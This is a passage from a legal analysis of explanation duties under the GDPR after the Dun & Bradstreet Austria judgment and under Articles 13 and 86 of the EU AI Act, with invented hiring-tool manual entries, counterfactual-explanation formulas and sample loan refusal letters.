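The last row shows the biggest difference between the Court and its Advocate General. Richard de la Tour had proposed that the information be complete enough for the person to verify its accuracy and check for an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. The Court did not include this in its answer. It required the agency to describe its method truthfully, but did not give CK the means to check whether the agency had done so.

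CK had grounds for suspicion only because the agency's answer contradicted the refusal. If the agency had reported a poor score and attributed it to her income, she would have had no obvious reason to doubt the explanation. A person in that position depends on an authority or court to check the explanation, and may not know to ask for a check.

The judgment also leaves unclear whether an explanation must include the weights. The Advocate General thought that it should describe the criteria and their weighting. The Court's ruling mentions only procedure and principles, so a company might argue that it can withhold the weights. That argument will be weak where the person cannot understand her result without them. In CK's case, the statement about weights was almost the whole explanation, and it appeared to be wrong.

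The Court adopted only part of Selbst and Powles's minimum. It linked the explanation to GDPR rights, above all the right to contest the decision, but did not say that the explanation must enable someone to recognise discrimination under other laws.

### Whether the same standard applies under Article 86

*CJEU clarifies GDPR rights on automated decision making and trade secrets* (2025), by the law firm Covington, predicted that courts would probably take the judgment into account when interpreting Article 86 of the AI Act. BEUC goes further, arguing that the GDPR's definition of the right to explanation applies to the AI Act.

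BEUC relies partly on the word "meaningful". Article 86 shares little more than that adjective with the GDPR provision, so BEUC overstates the similarity when it says the wording is the same. The Court interpreted the whole GDPR phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" in several languages, and a court interpreting Article 86 would have to compare that article's own language versions. Still, it would be surprising if "meaningful" required useful and intelligible content in one EU law on automated systems and almost nothing in another. Article 86 also requires the explanation to be "clear", which covers part of what Article 12(1) of the GDPR requires.

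The argument from purpose relies on Recital 171, under which an explanation should give affected people a basis for exercising their rights. An explanation they cannot use does not serve that purpose. The recital is not binding, but the Court could use it to interpret Article 86, as it used Recital 71 of the GDPR in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

BEUC's argument from effective remedies depends less on the wording. Article 85 of the AI Act lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but that is hard to do if they cannot tell what went wrong. BEUC cites *Ligue des droits humains*, a case about police data, in which the Court of Justice held that people need enough information to decide whether going to court is worthwhile. That principle comes from Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees an effective remedy,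 so it applies beyond the GDPR.

The structure of Article 86 gives some further support to the view that the law requires a good explanation. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide an equivalent right, so the legislature must have thought that an explanation under another law could replace one under Article 86. Suppose a bank's software refuses one applicant automatically, while a loan officer refuses another after reading a score from the same software. If Article 86 set a much lower standard than the GDPR, the bank would owe the first applicant a true and usable explanation but could send the second an uninformative one.

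However, Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's "role" and the decision's "main elements", not of the logic. *Déjà vu*, an article in the *Journal of AI Law and Regulation* that compares the two provisions, concludes that Article 86 gives people complementary protection despite its similarities with the GDPR. A deployer could argue that a complementary right is separate and requires less than the GDPR does. On that view, "the system played an advisory role" would be a sufficient explanation of the role.

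Calling the system "advisory" is probably too little, because the explanation of its role must itself be meaningful. An applicant could learn how much influence the system could have had from a sentence such as "The loan officer saw your score before she read your file, and she needs a manager's approval to depart from it." But the difference in wording between the GDPR and Article 86 does affect what the explanation should contain. A deployer that copies its GDPR template into an Article 86 letter may describe the model well without saying how the staff used it.

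A more serious objection is that the AI Act mainly regulates products. The Court based its reasoning on the GDPR's right to contest a decision, and the AI Act has no equivalent. A loan applicant can complain to an authority about an infringement of the Act, but the Act does not entitle her to have the bank reconsider its decision. The rights that Recital 171 mentions must therefore often come from elsewhere, such as discrimination law or national administrative law. A court could still read Article 86 in the light of those rights, especially as the article appears under the heading "Remedies". But it would have to go further than the Court did in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

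Decisions are also harder to explain when a human makes them. The CJEU defined the GDPR explanation as an account of how a controller uses personal data "by automated means", but when a loan officer decides, part of the procedure takes place in her head. The bank can check its records to see what the system did, but the officer may not know how far the system's score influenced her. Her involvement does help in one respect, because she can write down her reasons when she decides. A requirement to explain what actually happened would then prevent the bank from inventing better reasons afterwards.

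*Right to explanation*, a post on the AI-Laws blog, avoids this difficulty by treating the two rights as nearly identical in scope. According to the post, decisions made with AI almost always meet the GDPR's requirement of automated processing. If so, the GDPR would take priority in most cases and the *Dun & Bradstreet* standard would apply directly. But this reading leaves out decisions in which a person exercises real judgment, where Article 86 matters most.

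Others think Article 86 is the stronger right. Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, call it a "full-fledged" right but doubt that Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR establish a substantive right to a detailed explanation. That doubt is hard to reconcile with the "genuine right" that the Court recognised, but their reading of Article 86 does not depend on it. A court could derive a demanding standard from the article's own text.

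An Article 86 explanation very probably has to be true and understandable, since a false or unreadable one is neither clear nor meaningful in any ordinary sense. It probably also has to help the person exercise whatever rights they have. Whether it has to reveal everything BEUC wants is much less certain, including signs that the system used biased data, lacked proper validation or ran without effective human oversight. A lack of oversight may belong to the system's "role". The quality of the training data and the validation of the model do not fit easily under either the system's "role" or the "main elements of the decision", and the applicant may have to leave them to the authority.

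BEUC, a consumer organisation, warns that without guidelines Article 86 could become a "purely formal obligation". It also wants deployers to give explanations without waiting for a request and, if they refuse one, to give reasons within a short deadline. Article 86 requires neither. If guidelines prove insufficient, BEUC would consider asking for clearer legislation. BEUC is arguing for what the law should achieve, and it partly concedes that the present text does not guarantee this.

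A deployer does not have to wait for a court to settle this question. If it explains what the system and its own staff actually did, in words the recipient can follow and use, it will probably comply with any reading of Article 86 less demanding than BEUC's. Relying on the minimal reading saves little work and risks a court rejecting that reading.

### Whether a good explanation protects anyone

Some critics doubt that even a good explanation helps the person who receives it much. Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, argues that after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the right to an explanation may calm people without helping them challenge a decision. The company chooses and writes the explanation and has an interest in not being held responsible, so it may prefer a version that reassures. Research on procedural justice has found that people can value a fair procedure even when it does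 not affect the outcome, so a polite and plausible letter might persuade someone to drop a justified complaint.

Metikoš adds that nobody can reliably explain some complex models, because people can produce several contradictory explanations of the same model. Metikoš also reads the Court as excluding technical information such as the formula and the training data, so independent experts cannot check what the company says. The GDPR therefore gives people a right to an explanation but, as Metikoš puts it, "not a right to an accurate explanation".

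This criticism reads the judgment too pessimistically in two respects. The Court held that a formula alone is not enough, but it did not forbid anyone to disclose or demand one. And a controller that must explain the principles it "actually applied" owes an accurate explanation. But the criticism is right that CK has no way of her own to check whether the explanation she received is accurate.

Metikoš also expects companies to use disputes over secrecy to delay, since data protection authorities and courts are already overloaded. CK's case supports this. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the judgment of the Court of Justice, longer than most people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract. The Court then left it to the Vienna court to decide exactly what the agency had to tell her.

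Article 86 may run into the same trouble. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025) studies cases on the GDPR right before courts and data protection authorities across the EU. The disputes concerned which decisions the right covers, what an explanation must contain and how to balance the right against competing interests. The paper finds that the AI Act leaves many similar questions unanswered and suggests using the GDPR cases to interpret it. That would give deployers some guidance before the first Article 86 judgments. Deployers could also reuse objections that others have already tried under the GDPR.

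Before the GDPR applied, Edwards and Veale (2017) argued in *Slave to the Algorithm* that explanations were unlikely to be a complete remedy. They saw more promise in other parts of the GDPR, including the right to erasure, data protection impact assessments and certification. Assessments and certification have the advantage of not depending on an individual to notice that something is wrong.

None of this justifies accepting worse explanations, since a person who receives an empty letter has even less to work with. Metikoš also wants to keep the right, and hopes that courts will read Article 86 as requiring "intrinsically interpretable" models, which are simple enough for people to follow directly. Metikoš admits that this would take a radically different interpretation of the law, and Article 86 does not mention the choice of model. But the law could lead to a similar result less directly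 because, as Selbst and Powles pointed out in 2017, companies cannot lawfully use a technology for a purpose if it cannot provide what the law requires. A deployer that cannot find out why its system marked an applicant down may be unable to give her a true explanation, and would then have a legal reason to choose a simpler system.

### Who distinguished "formal" from "substantive" compliance

The distinction between formal and substantive compliance is hard to trace to Wachter and her colleagues, because no text of theirs has been found that draws it in those words. Their 2017 article distinguishes explanations by what they explain and when they are given, not by the quality of compliance.

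In 2017, Wachter and colleagues warned that the GDPR's imprecise language risked making it "toothless". They also saw a loophole in the word "solely", since a company might escape the rules on automated decisions by giving a human a nominal role in them. In both cases, they worried that companies could follow the wording of the law while defeating its purpose. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell added in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* that some explanations may offer people little, and in 2024 Wachter criticised the AI Act's reliance on companies' assessments of their own systems.

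The labels are therefore fair to use for these arguments, but they are neither a quotation from Wachter and her colleagues nor a test they proposed. Citing the 2017 article as authority for a duty of substantive compliance would be a worse mistake, because Wachter and her colleagues argued that the GDPR did not require the better explanations they wanted, and they asked the legislature to change that.

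## Writing the provider's instructions for use

Article 13 of the AI Act is more explicit about quality than Article 86, and a provider can read its three paragraphs as a specification. In the European Commission's consolidated text, paragraph 1 covers how the system must be designed, and paragraph 2 sets the quality required of the instructions for use. Paragraph 3 lists the minimum the instructions must contain, including the system's intended purpose, accuracy, known risks, required human oversight and maintenance.

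Only paragraph 3 works as a checklist. A document with an entry under every heading still breaches paragraph 2 if the entries are wrong or unreadable. No document can satisfy paragraph 1 by itself, because paragraph 1 governs the system's design. If a hiring tool gives recruiters a score and keeps no record of what produced it, they cannot learn why a particular candidate scored 41, even from an excellent manual.

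A breach of paragraph 1 or 2 is harder to prove than a missing entry. Nannini (2024), in *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, notes that the Act has no metrics for whether an explanation is relevant, complete or actionable, and warns that this may favour "token transparency". Harmonised standards may supply some measures. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Commission also plans guidelines on compliance to supplement those on classification. Until these exist, providers have to rely on the ordinary meaning of the Act's wording.

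### What each quality word requires

Paragraph 2 uses seven adjectives to set its requirements, and no court has yet applied them. Each entry in this table comes from an imaginary manual for a hiring tool and would probably fail one of those requirements.

| Adjective | What would breach it |
|---|---|
| Concise | The advice on reading a score is on page 71, after 70 pages of test logs |
| Complete | Every heading has an entry, but none mentions that the tool often misreads scanned CVs, which the provider knows |
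| Correct | The provider cannot reproduce the stated accuracy, or the figure belongs to an older version |
| Clear | "Performance may vary in certain contexts", with no indication of which contexts or by how much |
| Relevant | A hospital that hires nurses receives test results for software engineers |
| Accessible | The manual is on a website that only the employer's IT department can open |
| Comprehensible | "AUC: 0.87", with no explanation for recruiters |

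"Correct" is the easiest of these to test. Article 13(3)(b)(ii) covers both the accuracy the provider measured and the accuracy that "can be expected", so the entry has to contain a test result and a forecast. The test result is correct if rerunning the same version on the same data with the same measure gives the same figure. A provider cannot show that the figure is right unless it can repeat its own test.

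The forecast can be wrong even if the test result is right, because the deployer may use the system on people who differ from those in the test. Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2025), mention COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. Wisconsin used it before anyone had completed a study of whether it worked for the state's population.

An accuracy figure also needs a definition. The Act does not define accuracy, and the Commission's request for technical standards uses the word for a system's general ability to do its task. That is wider than the usual statistical meaning, as Schnurr (2025) notes in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE. A figure that was correct for one version of a system may also be wrong for the next. Schnurr recommends that the instructions for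 each new version list what has changed since the last major one.

Instructions that are both concise and complete are difficult to write. Providers only have to give deployers a selection from their much longer technical documentation, but Schnurr argues that the selection must keep enough detail for the deployer to draw useful conclusions. One workable rule is to include a fact if knowing it would change how the deployer uses the system. By this rule, the instructions should mention the problem with scanned CVs, because a recruiter who knew about it would open the original document, but they can usually omit the name of the algorithm that trained the model.

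Schnurr suggests starting from *model cards*, a format that developers already use to describe a model's purpose, training data and test results. But a card that covers only the model would be incomplete. In a hiring tool, for example, separate software may extract the facts from a CV before the model scores them, and a mistake there produces a bad score even if the model works perfectly.

Whether a manual is comprehensible depends on which of the deployer's staff have to use it. An employer's data scientists may follow a text that its recruiters cannot, but the recruiters interpret the scores. The provider's engineers are therefore poor judges of their own manual, since they may already know what an AUC of about 0.87 means. For recruiters, they could write: "Given one suitable and one unsuitable applicant chosen at random, the tool ranks the suitable one higher about 87 times in 100."

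### Whether a provider may leave out an explanation function

Two entries in the paragraph 3 list begin with "where applicable". Point (b)(iv) covers the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Point (b)(vii) covers information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A provider might argue that neither point applies if its system has no function for explaining individual results, and that it may therefore sell the system as it is.

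Schnurr's reading gives this provider considerable support. Like Wachter and colleagues in 2017, he distinguishes how a system works in general from the reasons for a particular output. In his view, information about the system's characteristics, performance and limitations will generally be enough for deployers to interpret its outputs as the Act requires. Providers would need methods for explaining individual outputs only where the risks were severe and no other measure would deal with them. He wants guidelines or standards for each field to identify those cases.

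His reasons are largely technical. A provider can make individual outputs understandable by using a simple model, such as a short decision tree. Schnurr thinks this usually reduces accuracy, though he acknowledges that some researchers disagree. The provider can instead keep a complex model and add a *post-hoc explanation*, an estimate made afterwards of which inputs mattered. These estimates can be wrong. LIME, a popular method, sometimes gives contradictory explanations of the same case. Schnurr also cites research showing that people adapt their decisions to the explanations they see, including in later cases. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) write in *Get Your Act Together* that an incorrect explanation is arguably more damaging than none. Schnurr suggests that telling users how uncertain an output is may sometimes reduce the risk more effectively.

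He also relies on a 2023 analysis by Panigutti and colleagues, who used software for supervising exams as their example. They concluded that good documentation, instructions and organisational measures could meet the Act's requirements without special explanation methods, but they were analysing the Commission's 2021 draft. Schnurr's project received support or input from Amazon and Microsoft, among others, and companies that sell AI systems benefit from a lenient reading. Public regulators also took part, and CERRE states that none of these organisations is responsible for the contents.

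Nannini reads the Act more strictly, as requiring providers to build the capacity for explanation into high-risk systems. Kaminski and Selbst also conclude that providers owe deployers explanations of their systems. But they base this on the same two points, which include the words "where applicable", so a provider could still argue that the points do not apply to its product.

The uncertainty goes back to the 2021 draft. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) found that Article 13 left open what interpretability required technically. If the law required input data to be entirely traceable, nobody could use opaque models for high-risk purposes, but the draft arguably contained no duty to explain at all. Gallese (2023), in *The AI Act proposal*, asked whether the draft, the GDPR and Convention 108+, an international data protection treaty, together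 established a right to technical explainability and, if not, whether the EU should create one.

*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) found a less direct basis for the strict reading in the draft of Article 14, on human oversight, which required that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly. To check a single result, they often need an explanation of it as well as a general description of the system. The adopted Article 14(4) keeps the requirement but adds "as appropriate and proportionate", so it does not require an explanation function in every system.

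The words "where applicable" give a provider less freedom than they seem to. They qualify two entries in a list but do not appear in paragraph 1, so a provider that leaves either entry blank must still supply a system whose output deployers can interpret. They also do not appear in point (d) of the list, which requires the instructions to describe the technical measures "put in place" to help deployers interpret outputs. A provider that has put no such measures in place must be able to justify that, because Annex IV requires its technical documentation to assess which ones the system needs.

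Point (vii) will almost always apply, because paragraph 1 requires every high-risk system to produce output that deployers can interpret, and it is hard to think of one whose output needs no guidance. Providers have more room to treat point (iv) as inapplicable. For example, if a recruitment tool awards ten points for each year of relevant experience and twenty for a qualification, the recruiter can see how it reached the total, and a separate explanation function would add nothing.

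With a neural network that scores recorded interviews, by contrast, the recruiter can learn from the manual how often the tool makes mistakes, but not whether it transcribed this candidate's answer correctly. She therefore cannot tell when to disregard a score, which is part of using it appropriately. The strict reading is more convincing for such a tool, although it may not require much. Showing the recruiter the transcript behind the score would reveal any transcription error without requiring the provider to explain the whole network.

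### How the deployer's duties depend on the instructions

Article 13(1) links the degree of transparency to the duties in Section 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. These include the deployer's duties under Article 26, and a deployer can hardly perform several of them with uninformative instructions.

| What Article 26 requires of the deployer | What the deployer needs from the provider |
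|---|---|
| Use the system according to its instructions | Instructions specific enough to follow |
| Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority | What these people must know, and when they should override the system |
| Ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative | A description of the data the system needs |
| Monitor the system and report risks and serious incidents | The normal level of performance, and the signs that something is wrong |
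| Keep the system's logs, usually for at least six months | How to collect, store and read the logs |

Kaminski and Selbst describe an accountability "hand-off" from provider to deployer, which they think may fail for human oversight. The provider decides how much oversight the system needs and designs the system to allow it. The deployer must assign suitable people and follow the instructions, but the Act directly imposes few other oversight duties on it.

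The manual's wording therefore largely determines what the deployer has to do. If it contains only the sentence "Users should exercise professional judgement", a recruiter who accepts every score may not be breaking any instruction. If it tells recruiters to read every application that shows a career break, an employer whose recruiters skip this step breaches Article 26. A vague manual weakens the deployer's duty as well as the provider's explanation.

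The technical documentation under Article 11 is written for authorities, who use it to check whether the system complies with the Act. The deployer has no general right to see it. Gyevnar and colleagues call this "compliance-oriented" transparency and distinguish it from the "user-empowering" kind in Article 13. But a deployer can use the list of what the documentation must contain to work out what it can reasonably ask for. For example, the instructions must cover performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate", whereas Annex IV requires the documentation to include accuracy for such groups without that qualification. A provider that leaves group results out of its instructions should therefore still have them on file. In hiring, it would be hard to justify withholding them, because the employer is liable for discrimination.

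The link to the affected person's right to an explanation is less secure. Article 13(1) ties transparency to the obligations in Section 3, which does not include Article 86, so it does not expressly require enough transparency for a deployer to explain its decisions to the people affected. Recital 72 is broader, because it describes transparency as a way to help deployers fulfil their obligations under the Act as a whole. Schnurr sees less need for the link because he reads Article 86 as covering the system's role and not its output. But Article 86 also covers the main elements of the decision, and an employer that rejected someone because of a low score can hardly describe those elements without knowing what lowered the score.

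The provider has made it impossible for an employer in this position to give an explanation. The employer could ask the provider to investigate the individual case, but that will be slow and will fail if the system kept no record. It is better to raise the matter before buying. Since Article 13 does not apply yet, the employer should secure by contract both the instructions and a way to find out what influenced an individual score.

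### Two entries for a hiring tool

Suppose a provider sells a tool that scores applications for customer-service jobs from 0 to 100 and recommends an interview for anyone who scores 60 or more. The tool and the figures below are invented.

The accuracy entry raises a problem that is common in hiring. As Schnurr points out, there is often no agreed truth about who the right candidate was, so it is unclear what an accurate result would be. A provider can satisfy the list without mentioning this:

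> **Accuracy.** The system achieved 89% accuracy in validation testing.

The sentence may be true, but the employer cannot tell what the tool got right 89% of the time. Nor can it tell whether 89% is good. If 80% of the applicants in the test were unsuitable, a tool that recommended nobody would have been 80% accurate. The provider could describe the same test like this:

> **Accuracy.** We tested version 3.2 on 2,000 applications for customer-service jobs at six employers in Austria and Germany. We had not used these applications to train the tool. Experienced recruiters, who did not see the scores, judged 400 applicants suitable for interview and 1,600 unsuitable. The tool's recommendations matched their judgments for 1,780 applicants (89%). It recommended 300 of the suitable applicants and 120 of the unsuitable ones. It missed 36 of the 80 suitable applicants with a career break of more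 than a year, compared with 64 of the other 320. You should read every application that shows such a break, whatever its score. These figures measure agreement with recruiters, not later performance in the job. We have not tested the tool for other kinds of job or on CVs in languages other than German.

An employer can act on this. It knows that the tool misses a quarter of suitable applicants overall and 45% of those with a long career break. Since women take more parental leave than men, the higher figure is also a warning of possible sex discrimination. An employer in Spain can see that the forecast may not hold for its applicants.

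The entry on interpreting scores might begin as three sentences that appear in some form in many manuals:

> **Interpreting scores.** Scores range from 0 to 100. A higher score indicates a stronger candidate. Users should exercise professional judgement.

The second sentence is arguably incorrect, because the provider tested the tool against recruiters' opinions and not against how well people did the job. The third gives the recruiter no help in deciding when her judgement should prevail. A usable entry would explain what the number means and what to do with it:

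> **Interpreting scores.** The score shows how closely an application resembles those that experienced recruiters considered suitable for interview. It is not a percentage chance of success in the job. The table shows how many applicants recruiters judged suitable in our test:
>
> | Score | Applicants | Judged suitable |
> |---|---|---|
> | 80–100 | 150 | 130 |
> | 60–79 | 270 | 170 |
> | 40–59 | 380 | 75 |
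> | 0–39 | 1,200 | 25 |
>
> Saving the same CV in a different file format changed its score by up to four points. Do not prefer one applicant to another because of a difference that small.
>
> Click on a score to see the facts that the tool took from the CV and the three that lowered the score most. Before you reject anyone who scored between 40 and 59, read the application and check these facts against it. If one is wrong, correct it and run the score again. Save the page with the application, because you may need it to explain a rejection.

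The table shows why it is worthwhile for recruiters to read applications in the 40–59 band. In the test, this would have meant reading 380 more applications, including 75 from the 100 suitable applicants the tool had missed. The provider must also make sure that the three facts on the page are the ones that lowered the score. Otherwise, the employer will pass a false explanation on to the applicant.

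If the tool had no such page, the provider would have to write that it cannot show why an application received its score. It might also advise employers never to reject anyone on the score alone. That would be honest, but it would make little sense for a product sold to cut 400 applications to the 30 that a recruiter reads. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification address a similar inconsistency, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. A general-purpose AI system may count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in both its marketing and its instructions. Similarly, a provider that advertises its tool for filtering applicants is unlikely to escape the design duty in paragraph 1 by warning against filtering in the manual.

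## Writing the explanation for the affected person

A recruiter who follows the hiring tool's manual will have saved a page with the candidate's score and the three facts that lowered it most. The employer can use that page when it writes to a rejected candidate. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) similarly proposes that providers supply "Explanation Cards" under Article 13, which deployers could use in their explanations under Article 86. But the provider cannot write the whole letter, because it does not know what the employer's staff did with the score.

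Article 86 covers the system's role and the decision's main elements but does not specify what either includes. The joint guidelines that the Commission and the EDPB are preparing may help.

### The role of the system in the procedure

Suppose the tool gives a candidate 52 points, below the 60 at which it recommends an interview, and the employer rejects her. The employer could explain the tool's role like this:

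| What to explain | What the employer could write | What the candidate could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| What the system produced | "Our software gave your application 52 points out of 100. It recommends an interview at 60 or more." | Ask which facts lowered the score and correct any that are wrong |
| Who saw the result, and when | "A recruiter saw the score before she read your application." | Ask for someone who has not seen the score to read the application |
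| How much it counted | "We interviewed 14 of the last 200 applicants who scored between 40 and 59." | Argue that the employer draws strongly on the score, so that the GDPR right applies too |
| Whether a person could depart from it | "Recruiters can invite applicants with lower scores without asking a manager." | Ask why the recruiter did not do so in this case |

How much the score counted is the hardest of these to describe honestly, and the employer's records are a better source than the recruiter's impression. If recruiters reject 93% of people with scores like the candidate's, calling the score "advisory" would mislead her.

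If no recruiter opened the application, the employer has to write that instead. The candidate could then object that the manual tells employers to read every application that scores between 40 and 59 before rejecting it.

Some deployers will try to explain less. In MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation*, Simona Demkova of Leiden University imagines an officer who refuses someone a travel authorisation after a search in ETIAS. This is the EU's system for screening visitors who do not need a visa. The officer explains that the search led to the refusal and the output was "manually verified". Demkova thinks this would most likely satisfy Article 86, although the traveller would not know how to defend himself.

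That may be too pessimistic about the law, since an explanation that the reader cannot use is hard to call meaningful. But the officer's wording is tempting because it is true and sounds reassuring. The letter should make clear whether she checked the spelling of the traveller's name or considered for herself whether he posed a risk, since "verified" could mean either.

### The main elements of the decision

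On a sensible reading, an element is "main" if the decision might have been different without it. That includes the facts that led to a refusal and the rule or judgement applied to them, whether they came from the system or from staff. If the recruiter rejected the candidate because she has no driving licence, the employer has to write that, even if the tool did not process licence data.

The letter should give specific facts, not just categories such as "employment history", which a candidate can't check. If the employer writes that the software found a gap from March 2022 to June 2023, she can reply that she was working then and that the tool misread her scanned CV. Or she can accept that there was a gap but contest the rule that counts it against her, for instance because she was on parental leave. The letter should also give the source of each fact, because a person who disputes an entry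 in a credit register may need the register to correct it.

If the GDPR also applies, the letter has to cover the system's method. General information about the method can mislead on its own. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of a model that may give income half the weight across all applicants, while credit history decides a particular case. Górski also quotes the data protection authorities' guidelines, under which the organisation should name the categories of data, explain why it considers them pertinent, and explain how it built and used the profile. Many letters leave out why the data are pertinent, but a person needs to know the reason for a rule to contest it.

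Górski argues more broadly that consumers need a justification of the decision, not a technical account of how it was produced. A judge's written reasons set out the facts, the law and an argument connecting them, and nobody expects them to describe the judge's brain activity. A judge who relies on an expert also cannot simply write that the expert decided the case. By the same reasoning, a bank should not simply write that an agency's score was too low.

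This is good advice on what to add to a letter, but it would be risky as a replacement for the technical account. A bank could write a persuasive justification unrelated to why its system refused the loan. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a controller must explain the procedure it actually applied, so any justification has to match that procedure.

### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter and colleagues proposed a way to explain a decision without describing the system's inner workings. A *counterfactual explanation* states which facts would have had to be different, and by how much, to change the result if everything else stayed the same. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone whose annual income is £30,000 but would have approved it if that income had been £45,000.

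Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change something to get a better result next time. A counterfactual can serve all three aims, though not always equally well. They recommended giving counterfactuals even when the law doesn't require them, for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, and whether or not a human took part.

With a simple scoring rule, anyone can find counterfactuals with a pencil. With a neural network, a computer has to search for them. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights until its outputs fit the data. The search leaves the weights alone and adjusts the person's data until the output changes. It looks for the altered data x′ that solve this problem:

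> minimise over x′, maximise over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)
>
> where d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

| Symbol | Meaning | For a loan applicant |
|---|---|---|
| x | The person's actual data | Her income, time at her address and missed payments |
| x′ | The altered data | The same, but with a higher income |
| f | The trained model, so f(x′) is its output for the altered data | The scoring system |
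| y′ | The desired output | The lowest score that the bank approves |
| λ | A number that sets how heavily missing the desired output counts | Chosen by the search |
| d(x, x′) | The distance between the actual and the altered data | How much would have to change |
| k | One item of data, with actual value xₖ and altered value x′ₖ | Income |
| Σₖ | The sum over all items | Income, address and payments together |
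| MADₖ | The median absolute deviation of item k, a measure of how much it varies between people | The typical gap between an applicant's income and the median income |

The first part of the formula is large when the altered data give an output far from the desired one, and the second is large when the altered data differ a lot from the real data. The search starts with a value of λ and finds the x′ that makes the total smallest. It then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to the desired one. Because a search can get stuck on a poor solution, Wachter and colleagues ran it from several random starting points. The different solutions can serve as several explanations of the same decision.

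To calculate the MAD for income, the bank takes the gap between each applicant's income and the median income, then finds the median of those gaps. Dividing by the MAD puts euros and years on a comparable scale. Adding up the differences without squaring them also tends to produce solutions that change only one or two items, which are easier to put into a sentence.

Wachter and colleagues tested the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. Even this network had 941 weights, too many to explain one by one. Their first distance measure squared the differences between the original and proposed values without adjusting for each variable's scale. With this measure, the search proposed impossible values, such as a race of 0.3 when race was coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. They ran the search again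 with race fixed at 0 and then at 1, kept the closer solution and switched to the distance measure above. For one black student with a below-average prediction, they found that the prediction would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and been white.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank decides on small loans automatically, using this invented rule:

> Score = 400 + 4 × (monthly income in hundreds of euros) + 6 × (years at current address) − 50 × (missed payments in the past two years)

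It approves applications that score at least 500. An applicant earns €2,400 a month, has lived at her address for two years and has one missed payment on record. Her score is 400 + 96 + 12 − 50 = 458, so the bank refuses the loan. Any of these changes would have reversed the decision:

| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments instead of one | 508 | 1.0 |
| Monthly income of €3,450 instead of €2,400 | 500 | 2.1 |
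| Nine years at her address instead of two | 500 | 2.3 |

The distances assume that the MAD is €500 for income and three years for time at an address. If most applicants have no missed payments, the median and the MAD for missed payments are both zero, and the formula divides by zero. The bank then has to choose a value to replace the MAD, in this case 1. It also has to restrict the search to whole numbers, or the nearest solution would be 0.16 missed payments.

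The order of the changes depends partly on the bank's other applicants. If their time at an address varied more, with a MAD of eight years, the third change would have a distance of 0.9 and come first, even though her data and the scoring rule stayed the same.

The GDPR and consumer credit law both cover this refusal, and Górski argues that consumer credit law leaves no room for Article 86 in credit scoring. The bank can still organise its letter around the role of the system and the main elements of the decision.

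### Three letters to the applicant

The bank could write only that it had weighed her data:

> Thank you for your application. Our system assessed your financial circumstances, your payment history and other relevant data, and gave each factor its appropriate weight. On this basis, we cannot offer you a loan.

Nothing in this letter is clearly false, so it may pass the test of truth, but only because it contains so little. The applicant can understand each sentence and still not know why the bank refused the loan. She cannot act on the letter either, because the bank does not mention the missed payment on her record, and she is unlikely to guess that "other relevant data" means her time at her address.

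German regulators have fined companies for replies of this kind. Berlin's data protection authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000 in May 2023, according to the database Enforcement Tracker. The bank had automatically refused a credit card to a customer with a good credit history and a high income. When he asked why, it gave him only general information about its scoring procedure, according to MTR Legal's *Bank fined for GDPR breach*. Hamburg's authority, the HmbBfDI, reported in its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* that it had fined a financial company €492,000 for not giving sufficient information to creditworthy customers whose card applications the company had automatically rejected. The company had replied with boilerplate, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

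The bank could instead send the formula:

> Your score was 458. We approve applications with a score of at least 500. We calculate the score as 400 + 4I + 6A − 50M, where I is your monthly income in hundreds of euros, A is the number of years at your current address and M is the number of missed payments in the past two years.

This letter is true and more useful than the first, at least to someone who is comfortable with algebra. If the applicant believes that she has never missed a payment, she can put in her own figures, get 508 and realise that the bank's data must differ from hers. She can also work out the effect of any change. Many applicants could not or would not do this.

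The bank could argue that a sum of four terms is not the kind of complex formula that the Court of Justice rejected. But the letter also omits the values the bank used, so the applicant has to work backwards from her score to discover the missed payment.

A third letter could give her the data, the reasons and the changes that would have mattered:

> We have refused your application for a loan. Our scoring system made this decision, and no member of staff looked at your application. You scored 458 points and needed at least 500. The system used three facts. Your application form states that you earn €2,400 a month and have lived at your address for two years. The credit register shows that you missed one payment, a phone bill due on 3 February 2026. We count missed payments because people who have missed one recently are more likely to miss another. The missed payment lowered your score by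 50 points. Without it, you would have scored 508 and we would have approved the loan. If you did pay this bill on time, please send us proof. We will correct our data, calculate your score again and tell you how to have the register corrected. If the entry is right, we would still have approved the loan if you had earned €3,450 a month or had lived at your address for nine years. The missed payment will stop counting on 3 February 2028. If your income and address are still the same then, you will score more than 500 under our current rule. If your income is the same but you have just moved, you will score 496. You can reply to this letter to ask a member of staff to review this decision, to give us your point of view or to contest the refusal.

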